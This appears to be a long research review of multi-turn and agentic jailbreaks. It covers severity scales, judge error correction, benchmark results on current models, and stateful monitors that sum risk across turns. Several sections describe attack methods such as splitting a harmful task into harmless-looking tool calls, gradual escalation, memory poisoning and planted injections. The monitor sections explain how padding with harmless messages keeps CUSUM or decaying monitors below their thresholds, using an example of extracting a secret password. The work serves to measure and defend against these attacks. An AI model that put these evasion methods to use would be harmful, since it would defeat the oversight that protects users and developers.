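With the early safeguards on, the same jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks. A monitor doesn't have to be very sensitive to cause a drop that large. If a task took 200 tool calls and any block ended it, blocking about 1% of calls at random would be enough. The 10.0% is still a serious result because it measures completed tasks rather than isolated bad replies.

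After OpenAI made further fixes in response to this attack, the score was 0%. This shows that it repaired a known weakness, but it is poor evidence of robustness to new jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute found other jailbreaks in every round of its own testing.

For Astra, OpenAI switched to ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. A program gives partial credit by checking for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control of the process. The score for each flaw combines what the model achieved over five tries. Partial credit suits a long attack because an attacker with some skill may be able to finish what the model began.

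OpenAI reports that previously known cyber jailbreaks produced no "qualifying exploit outcomes" on the benchmark, but it doesn't define a qualifying outcome. If only complete exploits qualify, the jailbreaks could still have produced a good deal of partial progress. OpenAI also searched for new techniques and found more jailbreaks that elicited help with exploits, which it says it then addressed.

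STING also measures partial completion. Its tasks come from AgentHarm, a set of harmful agent tasks with handwritten checks on whether the agent used the right tools, in the right order and with suitable inputs. The AgentHarm score depends on how many checks the agent passes, while STING's ASR requires the agent to complete every phase. The two scores usually agree, with a correlation of 0.96, but Talokar and colleagues found exceptions. An agent can get a high ASR and a low AgentHarm score by satisfying the attacker from its own knowledge, without calling the tools. The reverse can happen when the agent calls the right tools but gets useless output. Reporting both scores guards against both errors.

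### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

ASR counts a trivial jailbreak and a disastrous one equally. When it redeployed Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with levels from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

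- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Output that needs an expert to sort good results from bad scores lower.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker knows it.
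- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that takes months of specialist work scores 0.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise Anthropic adds the four scores to set a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level but can't lower it. They might raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon.

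Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging software Log4j. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today rates CJS-0, because every scanner now detects it.

A severity rating can therefore become too high or too low over time. Capability gain shrinks as other tools improve, while discoverability can jump from zero to the maximum score when someone posts the technique online. A tester should date each rating and repeat it when circumstances change.

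The scale has no separate score for whether a jailbreak lasts through a long agent run. Breadth comes closest, since a broader technique is, according to Anthropic, more likely to cover every step of a harmful job. A full rating of an agent jailbreak should probably include a measure like the share of tasks completed, which OpenAI uses. Averaging CJS levels across a test would be a mistake, because the steps between them are meant to be exponential. Reporting how many jailbreaks reached each level is better.

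For Astra's outside testing, OpenAI ranked jailbreaks first by "coverage gain" against its own policies, then by how much they degraded the model's abilities. This ranking seems to measure a jailbreak against what the policy forbids, whereas Anthropic measures it against what attackers can already do. Getting Astra to do something prohibited but easy to do elsewhere could therefore count as a gain for OpenAI but as CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale.

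A shared standard may settle such differences. In September OpenAI said it was working with industry partners on a common rating system. In November *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a system modelled on CVSS, the usual severity score for software flaws. The proposed system grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

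### When the judge is wrong

The longer a run is, the more chances both the model and the judge have to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 0.5% of harmless replies as harmful, and its errors are independent, a run of 200 harmless replies has a 63% chance (1 − 0.995^200) of containing at least one false break, so a perfectly safe model would appear to fail in most runs of that length. False alarms from a live monitor accumulate in the same way and harm legitimate users.

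The scoring rule determines which kind of error accumulates. When a single harmful reply counts as a jailbreak, false positives accumulate. STING requires every phase to be complete, so one false positive rarely creates a false jailbreak, but missed completions can accumulate. Human checkers found that STING's completion judge detected 94% of real completions. If its errors were independent, it would detect three completed phases in a row, each at the first opportunity, only 83% of the time. Because the attacker tries again when the judge misses a phase, these errors probably make jailbreaks look slower than they were and sometimes cause them to be missed.

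In the same check, the judge's precision was 99%, meaning 99% of the completions it reported were real. Unlike the false positive rate, precision depends on how common real completions are. If half of the 260 samples were real completions, 99% precision would imply about one mistake among the 130 incomplete ones, a false positive rate of nearly 1%. That rate would be fine for a test where agents often comply, but on a robust model whose every reply is judged separately, it would produce more false breaks than real ones.

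A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them on average. If f is the false positive rate and r is the share of truly harmful replies that the judge catches, then:

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (r − f)

Suppose the judge marks 1% of replies as harmful, with f at 0.5% and r at 94%. The true rate is then about 0.53%, and roughly half the marked replies were harmless. When breaks are rare, a small error in f changes the corrected rate a lot. If f were 0.8%, the true rate would be only 0.2%. Measuring f well enough takes a lot of labelled data, since even a judge that makes no mistakes on 600 harmless replies might have an f as high as 0.5%.

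Rechecking every apparent break is often more practical. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's models covering 7,826 harmful requests, had five judge models review each apparent success and required at least four to agree. If a second check removed 90% of false positives, the chance of a false break in the 200-reply run would fall from 63% to about 10%. Judge models may share blind spots, in which case a panel removes fewer errors than five independent judges would. When only a few dozen breaks remain, people should read them all.

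Rechecking apparent jailbreaks can't find harmful replies that the first judge missed. To find those, someone has to read a random sample of the replies it marked harmless, preferably with extra samples from late in long runs, where the judge has the most context to process.

Control runs are also worth doing. In these, a simulated user carries out harmless tasks of the same length, with the same tools and judge, and the tester counts the runs in which the judge flags a break. This measures the false break rate per run directly, without assuming that the judge's errors are independent, which they probably aren't. When a program can verify the harmful result, as with a working exploit, the tester can avoid most of these problems by using that program instead of the judge.

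### Confidence intervals for correlated turns

Fifty runs of 200 turns produce 10,000 replies, but these are not independent. Replies in one run share a goal, an attacker and a conversation history, so they tend to succeed or fail together. A standard approximation of the effective sample size divides the number of replies by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of replies per run and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. Even with ρ at 0.05, the 10,000 replies give only as much information as about 900 independent ones. A confidence interval that treated all 10,000 as independent would be less than a third as wide as it should be.

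Runs can be correlated too. STING's English test has 176 prompts, but they are four versions of each of 44 harmful tasks. Talokar and colleagues report an ASR of 49.8%, plus or minus 10.2 points, for GPT-5.1 on the 88 prompts that don't name the tools, two per task. That is about the margin 88 independent prompts would give. If the two versions of each task always succeeded or failed together, the real margin would be nearly 15 points. Their formula for the survival curve's uncertainty also assumes independent cases, so those intervals are probably too narrow as well.

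The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap. The tester randomly draws as many harmful goals as the test set contains, with replacement, and includes all the prompt versions, runs and turns for each goal drawn. The tester then recalculates the ASR, survival curve or RMJD, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To compare two models tested on the same goals, the tester uses the same draw for both each time and bootstraps the difference between their scores. This is more precise than checking whether two separate intervals overlap.

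The bootstrap fails when there are no successes, because every resample also has none. If none of 50 independent goals leads to a jailbreak, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is still about 6%. Running each goal a hundred times would make the estimate for those 50 goals more precise but provide little evidence about other goals. Similarly, attempting hundreds of CyberGym tasks with one universal jailbreak provides little evidence about other jailbreaks.

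Small uncertainties about a single attempt become large ones over a run. Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's fixed cyber jailbreak prompts, with a 95% interval from 88.4% to 94.4%. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each refused at that rate, the chance of at least one success would be 59%, with an interval from 44% to 71%. Real attempts on one goal aren't independent, so even that range is only illustrative. Measuring a model's robustness over ten attempts, or two hundred turns, requires tests of that length.

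## What multi-turn tests have found

Few published tests come close to 200 turns. The main benchmarks of 2026 use conversations of 2 to 20 turns, and developers have since replaced most of the models tested. In nearly all of these benchmarks, attackers got more harmful help over several turns than by asking directly, but the size of the effect varies widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had the largest increase in harmful help of six models in one benchmark but gave fewer unsafe replies with every turn in another.

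### Splitting a harmful task into steps

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, tested agents in 28 simulated environments, such as an online shop and an office workspace with email and a calendar. Their 644 test cases each set a harmful task and fall into five families of attack, with a different turn limit for each:

- Intent hijacking (7 turns) uses an invented persona and backstory to persuade the agent to carry out the whole task.
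- Tool chaining (20 turns) breaks the task into tool calls that each look harmless, and asks for them one at a time.
- Objective drifting (15 turns) plants text in what the agent reads, such as product descriptions, to shift its goal gradually.
- Task injection (5 turns) plants instructions that add a harmful task to the user's own.
- Memory poisoning (12 turns) hides false user preferences in material that the agent stores and acts on later.

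The user is the attacker in two of the five attack families, intent hijacking and tool chaining. The other three are forms of prompt injection. In every family, an attacking model with its safety training removed revised its text after each reply. An attack counted as a success only if the agent completed the whole task.

| Attack success rate | Qwen-3 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
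|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | 78.1% | 74.0% | 53.3% | 59.8% | 46.2% | 27.2% |
| Tool chaining | 96.3% | 94.1% | 90.4% | 94.6% | 95.9% | 73.3% |
| Objective drifting | 92.2% | 79.2% | 67.4% | 73.7% | 15.8% | 5.3% |
| Task injection | 93.1% | 79.9% | 86.6% | 21.5% | 43.1% | 0.0% |
| Memory poisoning | 48.0% | 63.3% | 34.6% | 51.3% | 67.3% | 38.8% |
| Mean | 81.5% | 78.1% | 66.5% | 60.2% | 53.7% | 28.9% |

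The *AgentLAB* paper and its project page both give an overall figure of 69.9% for GPT-5.1, but the model's five scores average 60.2%. The overall figures for the other five models are simple averages, so 69.9% is probably a mistake. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were old when Jiang and colleagues ran the test, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since.

The tool-chaining row is the most relevant to jailbreaks. Claude resisted most of the other attacks but completed 73.3% of these tasks. Jiang and colleagues had checked that GPT-5.1 consistently refused the benchmark's harmful tasks when it saw them whole. When the attacker asked for one step at a time, it completed 94.6% of the tool-chaining tasks. The earlier steps were still in the conversation, so the model had enough information to work out what the requests were leading to.

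Each simple defense worked mainly against one kind of user attack. A safety reminder in the system prompt cut intent hijacking against Claude from 27.2% to 6.9%, but tool chaining only from 73.3% to 57.9%. Llama Guard, a classifier that screens messages, barely reduced intent hijacking (to 24.7%) but cut tool chaining to 46.7%. The pattern held for all six models.

AgentLAB directly compares multi-turn and one-step attacks only for task injection. Spreading the injection over several turns raised the success rate from 2.1% to 21.5% against GPT-5.1 and from 62.5% to 79.9% against GPT-4o. It made little difference against Gemini, and neither version succeeded against Claude. The one-step attack was a stock message, while the longer one could adapt, so the attacks differed in more than the number of turns.

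Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Unsafer in Many Turns*, using a benchmark called MT-AgentRisk. They collected 365 harmful requests for agents that use a browser, file system, terminal, database or note-taking app. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each request as a sequence of two to seven messages, just over three on average, with the same harmful goal. Some sequences disguise the harmful instruction and trigger it later, while others divide the task into harmless-looking pieces. Both types worked about equally well.

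Splitting the request raised the attack success rate for all six models they tested, by 16 percentage points on average:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5: 27 points
- Qwen3-Coder: 23 points
- GPT-5.2: 14 points
- Gemini 3 Flash: 13 points
- Seed-1.6: 10 points
- DeepSeek-V3.2: 9 points

The size of the increase is a poor guide to which model is safest. DeepSeek had the smallest increase because it already completed about 77% of the tasks when asked outright, which left little room for an increase. Claude had the largest increase but ended at 72%, below DeepSeek's 85%. A low success rate can also mean that the agent lacked the skill to finish the tasks. Of the runs that ended in neither completion nor refusal, 74% failed because of technical errors, so a more capable agent that refused just as often would probably have completed more of the harmful tasks.

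Li and colleagues also built a defense, ToolShield, that needs no retraining. When an agent gets a new tool, it reads the tool's documentation, writes test cases for possible misuse, and runs them in a sandbox. It then condenses the results into a list of safety lessons that stays in its context during real work. Across the six models, ToolShield reduced the success rate of the multi-turn attacks by an average of 30 percentage points. For Claude, the rate fell from 72% to 22%.

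With ToolShield on, Claude refused none of 170 harmless tasks, and its success rate on them fell only from 95.3% to 94.1%. The researchers also had a model write borderline harmless tasks and found no wrongful refusals on those. These results are encouraging, but the attack sequences were fixed in advance, and an attacker who could see the refusals and adapt would probably succeed more often. ToolShield's lessons may also hinder legitimate security testers more often than these tasks suggest.

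### Repeated strategies and other languages

Talokar and colleagues compared their ten-strategy STING attack with the original single-prompt versions of the same AgentHarm tasks, and with X-Teaming, which was designed for chatbots and had up to five strategies. The scores below measure how much of each harmful task the agent completed, out of 100.

| AgentHarm score | Single prompt | STING | X-Teaming |
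|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 72.7 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 61.8 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 50.9 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 34.1 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 32.3 | 2.2 |

The STING column overstates the effect of more turns because it takes the best score from all the strategies tried. Limiting the attacker to five strategies lowered the scores by about a tenth. X-Teaming did worse than asking directly against every model, even with several strategies. Its conversations are designed to get harmful text out of a chatbot, which doesn't necessarily get an agent to use its tools. Extra turns evidently help an attacker only if they move the task forward.

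Talokar and colleagues tested three agents in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. They did not find the pattern seen in earlier studies of chatbots, which were easier to jailbreak in languages with less text online. The study compared languages by hazard ratio, with English as the baseline. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any language. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to jailbreak in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, with the largest effect in Urdu (95% interval 1.18 to 2.08). Qwen3-Next was harder to jailbreak in Hindi and Telugu (95% interval for Telugu 0.44 to 0.74).

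Five of these 18 comparisons looked significant, and chance alone would produce about one, so some of the differences are probably real. Qwen may have appeared safe in Telugu partly because it was less competent. In the conversations, it often seemed to call the right tools but get output that was no use to the attacker. All three models did about equally well on harmless tasks in every language, but the scoring also gives credit for correct tool calls, so it might miss the same problem. A tester can't assume that English is the easiest or the hardest case, so it makes sense to test in every language the product supports.

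Longer reasoning didn't reliably make agents safer either. GPT-5.1 completed less of the harmful work at medium reasoning effort than with reasoning off, but slightly more at high effort than at medium.

A safety paragraph in the system prompt helped more than filtering messages, as it did in AgentLAB's intent-hijacking test. On Qwen3-Next, the paragraph cut the harmful-task score by 37% on average across the seven languages, but it also cut the harmless-task score by about 6%. OpenAI's moderation service cut the harmful-task score by 10%, and Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, cut it by less than 4% in every language.

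### Chatbot conversations

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assembled 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six user turns, covering 2,665 harmful goals. It tested them on five models that are small, old or both, including GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. On the first try, the scripts succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini 75% of the time according to one judge model and 80% according to another.

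For a small DeepSeek model, the same two judges gave 83% and 27%. People who checked a sample agreed with the judge that gave 83% on 77% of the replies, but with the GPT-based judge on only 13%, so the GPT-based judge seems to have missed a lot of harm. The other judge marked 60% of the harmless replies in the sample as harmful.

Song and colleagues also used a separate program to write single-turn attacks for the same goals. The scripted conversations succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. In one category where single-turn attacks were weak, six-turn scripts raised the success rate by 44.8 percentage points.

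However, a script entered the benchmark only after it had worked against a group of test models, and the researchers describe no similar filter for the single-turn attacks. Scripts of different lengths also pursue different goals. The comparison therefore shows that these conversations are effective attacks, but not how much of their effectiveness comes from using several turns.

*MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) tests medical advice. Each of 466 conversations begins with a patient's question, such as whether bleach is safe on a wound, and the user then presses for an answer three more times. The follow-ups are fixed messages, the same tactics reworded to fit the model's replies, or messages from an attacker model that can choose any tactic. The table gives the share of replies that a judge model rated unsafe at each turn.

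| Unsafe replies | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, fixed messages | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reworded tactics | 34.3% | 54.9% | 54.5% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, free choice of tactics | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, free choice of tactics | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

A single-turn test would have rated GPT-4.1-mini and Claude about equally safe, because their unsafe rates were statistically indistinguishable on the first turn. By the fourth turn, the rates differed by a factor of 19. Claude seems to have become more likely to recognize manipulation under pressure, since it explicitly pointed it out in 1% of its replies on the first turn and 39% on the fourth.

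These percentages treat each turn separately, which makes Claude look safer than it was over whole conversations. A user who gets dangerous advice on turn 1 still has it on turn 4, so at least 31.8% of Claude's conversations contained an unsafe reply. Counted by conversation, the gap between the models is at most about threefold. A factor of 19 is therefore the wrong number for estimating how many users could be harmed, although the difference is still large and the direction of each model's trend is informative.

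Claude's improvement may also depend on a weak attacker. GPT-4o-mini wrote the follow-ups, and about half of its second-turn messages in the GPT-4.1-mini runs only restated the question. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both attacker and target, the unsafe rate on turn 2 was 49.4%, compared with 28.3% when GPT-4o-mini was the attacker. The later turns of that experiment are unusable because the software passed the attacking Claude's refusals to the defending Claude as user messages. More than half of the attacker's fourth-turn messages were refusals.

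In a similar test of medical ethics in Japanese, *JMedEthicBench* (2026), the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. Models specialized for medicine scored lowest, below 4 by the third turn. As with GPT-4.1-mini, most of the drop came at the first follow-up. A median over many models would not show whether one of them improved, as Claude did.

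### Results for newer models

On its fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI reports refusal rates of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This gap probably overstates the improvement. As OpenAI explains in the system card, attacker models wrote the prompts specifically to get past earlier GPT models, and an attack that beats one model often fails against another. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra is less likely to have simply learned to recognize the attacks, but the test still puts older models at a disadvantage.

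There is less evidence about longer trajectories. OpenAI also tested the models against adaptive attackers over multiple turns, without the production safeguards, and reports that Astra did better than its predecessors. These attackers were quite different from the ones in Astra's training, so the result is some evidence that its robustness extends to unfamiliar attacks. But OpenAI presents the scores only in a graph, and the accompanying text doesn't give the number of turns, so readers can't tell whether the claim of robustness "across longer trajectories" refers to ten turns or several hundred.

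Some independent figures for other recent models come from Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*. They gave X-Teaming five turns to achieve each of 159 harmful goals, and then gave the failed attacks five more turns in the same conversation:

| Attack success rate | After 5 turns | After up to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 34.0% |
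| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 90.6% |

The three newer models all did better than Llama 3.3, which dates from 2024, but a published attack still succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash on about half the goals. Attack success rates were also still rising for every model, so a five-turn test would have understated what an attacker could do with a few more turns.

Expert testers have got through even the full safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute did so in every round of testing on GPT-5.6 that OpenAI had reported by launch. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI retested it on the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, trained the model itself to refuse more reliably, and began a new round of attacks with its latest automated attackers. It also said a round-the-clock team would respond to new findings. As with OpenAI's CyberGym result, passing a retest doesn't show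 how hard it would be to find a new jailbreak.

### Whether length itself causes failures

An attacker with more turns can make more attempts, learn from more replies, and divide the task into smaller pieces. The model also has to keep track of a longer history. Any of these could explain the results so far, and they call for different defenses. For instance, limiting attempts would help if persistence were the main cause, but would do little against an attacker who needs only three well-planned messages.

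Repeated attempts matter when the attack is already fairly good. When Song and colleagues replayed the same scripts against Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate rose from 68% on the first try to 94% within ten. The tries differed only in the randomness of the model's replies.

Moving a conversation gradually toward a harmful request works much better than repeating the request. *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, August 2026) reviews 45 multi-turn attack methods and reports some new experiments. The team, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and elsewhere, put the same harmful requests to four models in three ways. Asking once succeeded 24% of the time on average. Rephrasing the request after each refusal raised this to 27%. A conversation of similar length that began with safe, related topics and moved gradually toward the request succeeded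 73% of the time. The number of messages therefore can't account for most of the effect.

Their second experiment, on seven open models, gave less clear-cut results. They kept the number of turns fixed and varied the warm-up questions that came before the harmful request. The attack succeeded 89% of the time on average when the questions became steadily more harmful, 60% when they came in random order, and 77% when they all stayed mild. On two of the seven models, mild questions worked as well as steadily more harmful ones.

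Li, Wulianghai and colleagues cautiously conclude that organizing the harmful intent across turns has an effect beyond that of the amount of context. That seems about right for the models in these two experiments, which all date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may have learned to recognize gradual escalation, so the gap could be smaller now.

In October, Wei and colleagues tested how much of the conversation history a successful attack needs. They took successful attacks of up to five turns, removed the attacker's earliest messages, and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, where the target model wrote new replies. They call the smallest number of final messages that achieves the same result the "effective horizon".

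In 111 successful five-turn attacks on Llama 3.3 70B, the effective horizon averaged 51% of the original length, so between two and three messages were enough on average. In more than half of the successful two-turn attacks, the last message worked alone. This suggests that a long history was not what made the attacks succeed.

The early turns may have been needed to find the messages that worked, because the attacker wrote each message after seeing the replies to the previous ones. A defense that stops an attack early could therefore prevent it, even if someone who already had the final messages could skip the beginning. The estimate of one half may also be somewhat low. The researchers looked for the shortest version that succeeded, so one lucky reply could make an attack appear to need less history than it usually does. They suggest replaying each version several times for a more robust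 estimate.

Extra history can work against the attacker. Wei and colleagues continued failed X-Teaming attacks from the point where they had made the most progress. Five more turns raised the success rate by 10.5 points when the model was given the full history up to that point, and by 17.4 points when it was given only the part needed to recover that progress. Finding the shorter history takes extra replays, so the comparison isn't quite equal. The result still fits with Claude's growing suspicion in Sheoran and Hao's test, and with Jain and colleagues' finding that defenders resisted better when they were shown an attacker's earlier attempts.

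Stronger evidence suggests that adapting to the model's replies makes attacks more successful. In the medical test, rewording fixed tactics to suit each reply made almost no difference to GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe rate on the last turn (59.7% against 58.6%), but letting the attacker choose its tactics raised it to 78.8%. In Jain and colleagues' comparison, only attackers that could see the earlier exchanges won any battles. However, the sequences in MT-AgentRisk raised attack success by 16 points even though they were fixed in advance, so dividing or disguising the task must account for much of that increase.

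A smaller experiment in the same paper provides the best evidence that length itself makes a model somewhat easier to jailbreak. Li, Yu and colleagues lengthened the attacks on 70 tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two ways. Dividing the harmful task into smaller pieces raised the success rate to 58.6% at ten turns. Inserting simple, unrelated tasks between the original messages raised it by less. The unrelated tasks gave the attacker no new attempts and no useful replies, so the model may have lost track of how the harmful pieces fitted together.

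With only 70 tasks, each success rate has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. The inserted tasks also both lengthened the conversation and moved the harmful pieces further apart. Putting the same unrelated tasks before the first harmful message would lengthen the conversation without separating the pieces.

These experiments don't establish how well refusals hold up in an agent run with hundreds of tool calls. A direct test would use one fixed attack and place 10, 100 or 500 harmless tool calls before it in some runs, and between its steps in others. If the attack's success rate rose with the number of calls in both cases, length itself would be a problem, and developers would need to train refusals on much longer runs. If it rose only when the calls came between the steps, a monitor that can connect harmful steps far apart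 in the run would be more useful.

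## Monitors that read the whole conversation

A monitor must take earlier turns into account to connect harmful steps that are far apart. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines the failure of monitors that score each turn on its own. The failure occurs when the conversation as a whole breaks the policy, no single turn scores above the monitor's threshold, and a monitor that also used the history would score at least one turn above its own threshold.

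The condition about history excludes some real cases, such as the Las Vegas bomber's, whose reported questions were inconclusive even taken together.

Splitting a prohibited task into fragments is one of several ways harm can build up over a conversation. Mishra and colleagues also describe users who collect innocuous facts that together identify a person, and users who keep reframing a restricted request until the model's refusals soften. Lowering the threshold for blocking single messages would catch more of these attacks but also block more harmless questions.

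### Four ways to score a conversation

| Design | What the monitor uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score the latest turn | One turn | Misses intent spread over several turns |
| Score the joined transcript | All the text so far, as one input | Expensive for long runs, and a few suspicious lines can get lost in ordinary text |
| Add up per-turn scores | One number per turn and a running total | Only as good as the per-turn scores |
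| Encode turns separately, then combine them | A numerical summary of each turn, which a second network compares with the others | Needs many labelled conversations for training |

Joining all the messages into one text takes a lot of computation because the usual kind of network compares every token (a short piece of text) with every other. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 24 messages of 256 tokens each. Joined together, they require about 37.7 million comparisons in each layer of the network. Encoding them separately takes about 1.6 million, plus a little more to combine the results.

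A monitor that rereads the whole transcript so far after each of 200 equally long turns processes about 100 times as much text as one that reads each turn once, unless it can reuse its earlier computation.

### Adding up evidence over six turns

A sequential test weighs evidence as it arrives and stops as soon as there is enough. For each message, the monitor estimates how much more likely an attacker would be to send it than an ordinary user, given the conversation so far. This is the likelihood ratio. Its logarithm, ℓₜ, is positive for a suspicious message and negative for a reassuring one, and the monitor keeps a running sum:

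Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ, starting from S₀ = 0

Suppose a company's assistant has to keep a password secret, and the monitor stops the conversation when the sum reaches ln 100, or 4.61. At that point the messages as a whole are 100 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary user. The scores here are invented:

| Turn | The user asks | Likelihood ratio | ℓₜ | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
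| 1 | about the assistant's setup | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | for help with an email | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.18 |
| 3 | whether its instructions contain a secret | 3 | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| 4 | how many letters the password has | 4 | 1.39 | 2.67 |
| 5 | for the first letter | 8 | 2.08 | **4.75** |
| 6 | for a word that means the same | 5 | 1.61 | 6.36 |

The monitor fires on turn 5. If it scores the message before the assistant replies, the attacker never learns the first letter or gets to turn 6. A filter that judged each message alone and blocked at a ratio of 10 would have let all six messages through.

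If the ratios are accurate, a harmless conversation has at most a 1% chance of reaching the threshold, however long it runs. But accurate ratios are hard to get. A security researcher's messages might each look twice as likely to come from an attacker because of their subject. A monitor that treated each message as new evidence would fire on the seventh, although all seven mostly reflect the same fact about the user's job.

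### How a patient attacker stays under the threshold

With a plain running sum, an attacker can lower the score in advance by sending harmless messages. Fifty messages like the one in turn 2 would bring the sum down to about −11, and the questions in turns 3 to 6 would then raise it only to about −5.

The usual remedy is CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a method from industrial quality control that doesn't let the total fall below zero. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, use this version:

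Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ)

Λₜ is the log-odds of the turn's risk score, and κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. The alarm goes off when Gₜ reaches a threshold A.

The floor at zero prevents an attacker from building up credit, but it also lets harmless messages reset the total. In the password example, an attacker could add 23 harmless messages, spread out after turns 3, 4 and 5, to bring the total back to zero each time and keep it from ever rising above 2.08. In an agent run, ordinary tool calls between the harmful steps could have the same effect without any planning by the attacker.

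The floor also weakens the limit on false alarms. The same threshold of ln 100 now guarantees only that a harmless user gets at least 100 turns on average before a false alarm. That is too few for agents that run for hundreds of turns, so they need a higher threshold, which delays detection of real attacks.

Some monitors might instead let old evidence decay, for example by multiplying the previous sum by 0.8 at every turn. In the password example, this would delay the alarm to turn 6, after the assistant had revealed the first letter. An attacker whose messages all had a ratio of 2 would never trigger the alarm, because the sum would level off at 0.69 / (1 − 0.8), or about 3.5. The security researcher, whose scores are identical, would not trigger it either. Adding a second sum that decays more slowly would catch more patient attackers, but the researcher's sum would also grow larger.

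### How well the added scores work

Yan and colleagues tested their detector with and without CUSUM, which adds up evidence over a conversation. They used attack conversations that averaged about five turns and harmless ones about the same topics. CUSUM cut the share of harmless conversations flagged from 13.8% to 7.9%, but it also lowered recall, the share of attacks caught, from 93.8% to 88.7%. Alarms also came later with CUSUM, on average 1.11 turns before the first harmful reply instead of 1.49.

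On average, five existing classifiers that judged each turn separately raised the alarm slightly after the harmful reply. Real conversations would probably cause more false alarms for all of these systems, because GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations and the researchers replaced any that a safety classifier flagged.

Adding up per-turn scores helps only if attacks score higher than ordinary conversations. In *THRD* (2026), another multi-turn defense, 69% of attack conversations were in the highest risk band by turn 2 and 92% by turn 4. But *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that a CUSUM monitor caught only 12% of successful jailbreaks while flagging 15% of clean conversations, because the per-turn scores did little to distinguish the two.

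### When more history makes detection worse

Giving a classifier the earlier messages doesn't always help. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, ran a small version of Llama Guard 3 with and without the conversation history, each time setting the threshold to stop 5% of harmless conversations. On four test sets with AI-written attacks, the classifier missed between 22% and 48% of attacks without the history, and between 43% and 73% with it. On two sets with human-written attacks, the history made little difference.

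Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem also show how to guarantee the share of attacks that a monitor stops. The developer collects known attacks and picks the loosest threshold that would have stopped slightly more than the desired share of them before the first harmful reply. To stop 90% of new attacks on average, a developer with 60 known attacks needs a threshold that would have stopped at least 55 of them.

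The guarantee depends on new attacks coming from the same mix as the known ones. When the researchers set the threshold using some attack strategies and tested it on others, the guarantee held in most cases but not all. It also doesn't limit false alarms, since a monitor that stops every conversation would satisfy it. With false alarms held at 5%, the researchers' best detectors missed 3% to 13% of the AI-written attacks, but 20% and 47% of the attacks in the two human-written sets. Those two sets also used harmless conversations from real users, which may be harder to tell apart from attacks.

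*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that this difference can matter a great deal. The researchers tested GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts. GradSafe calculates which changes to the model's parameters would make a reply beginning with "Sure" more likely. These changes are called a gradient, and the detector measures how closely they match the gradient for known unsafe prompts.

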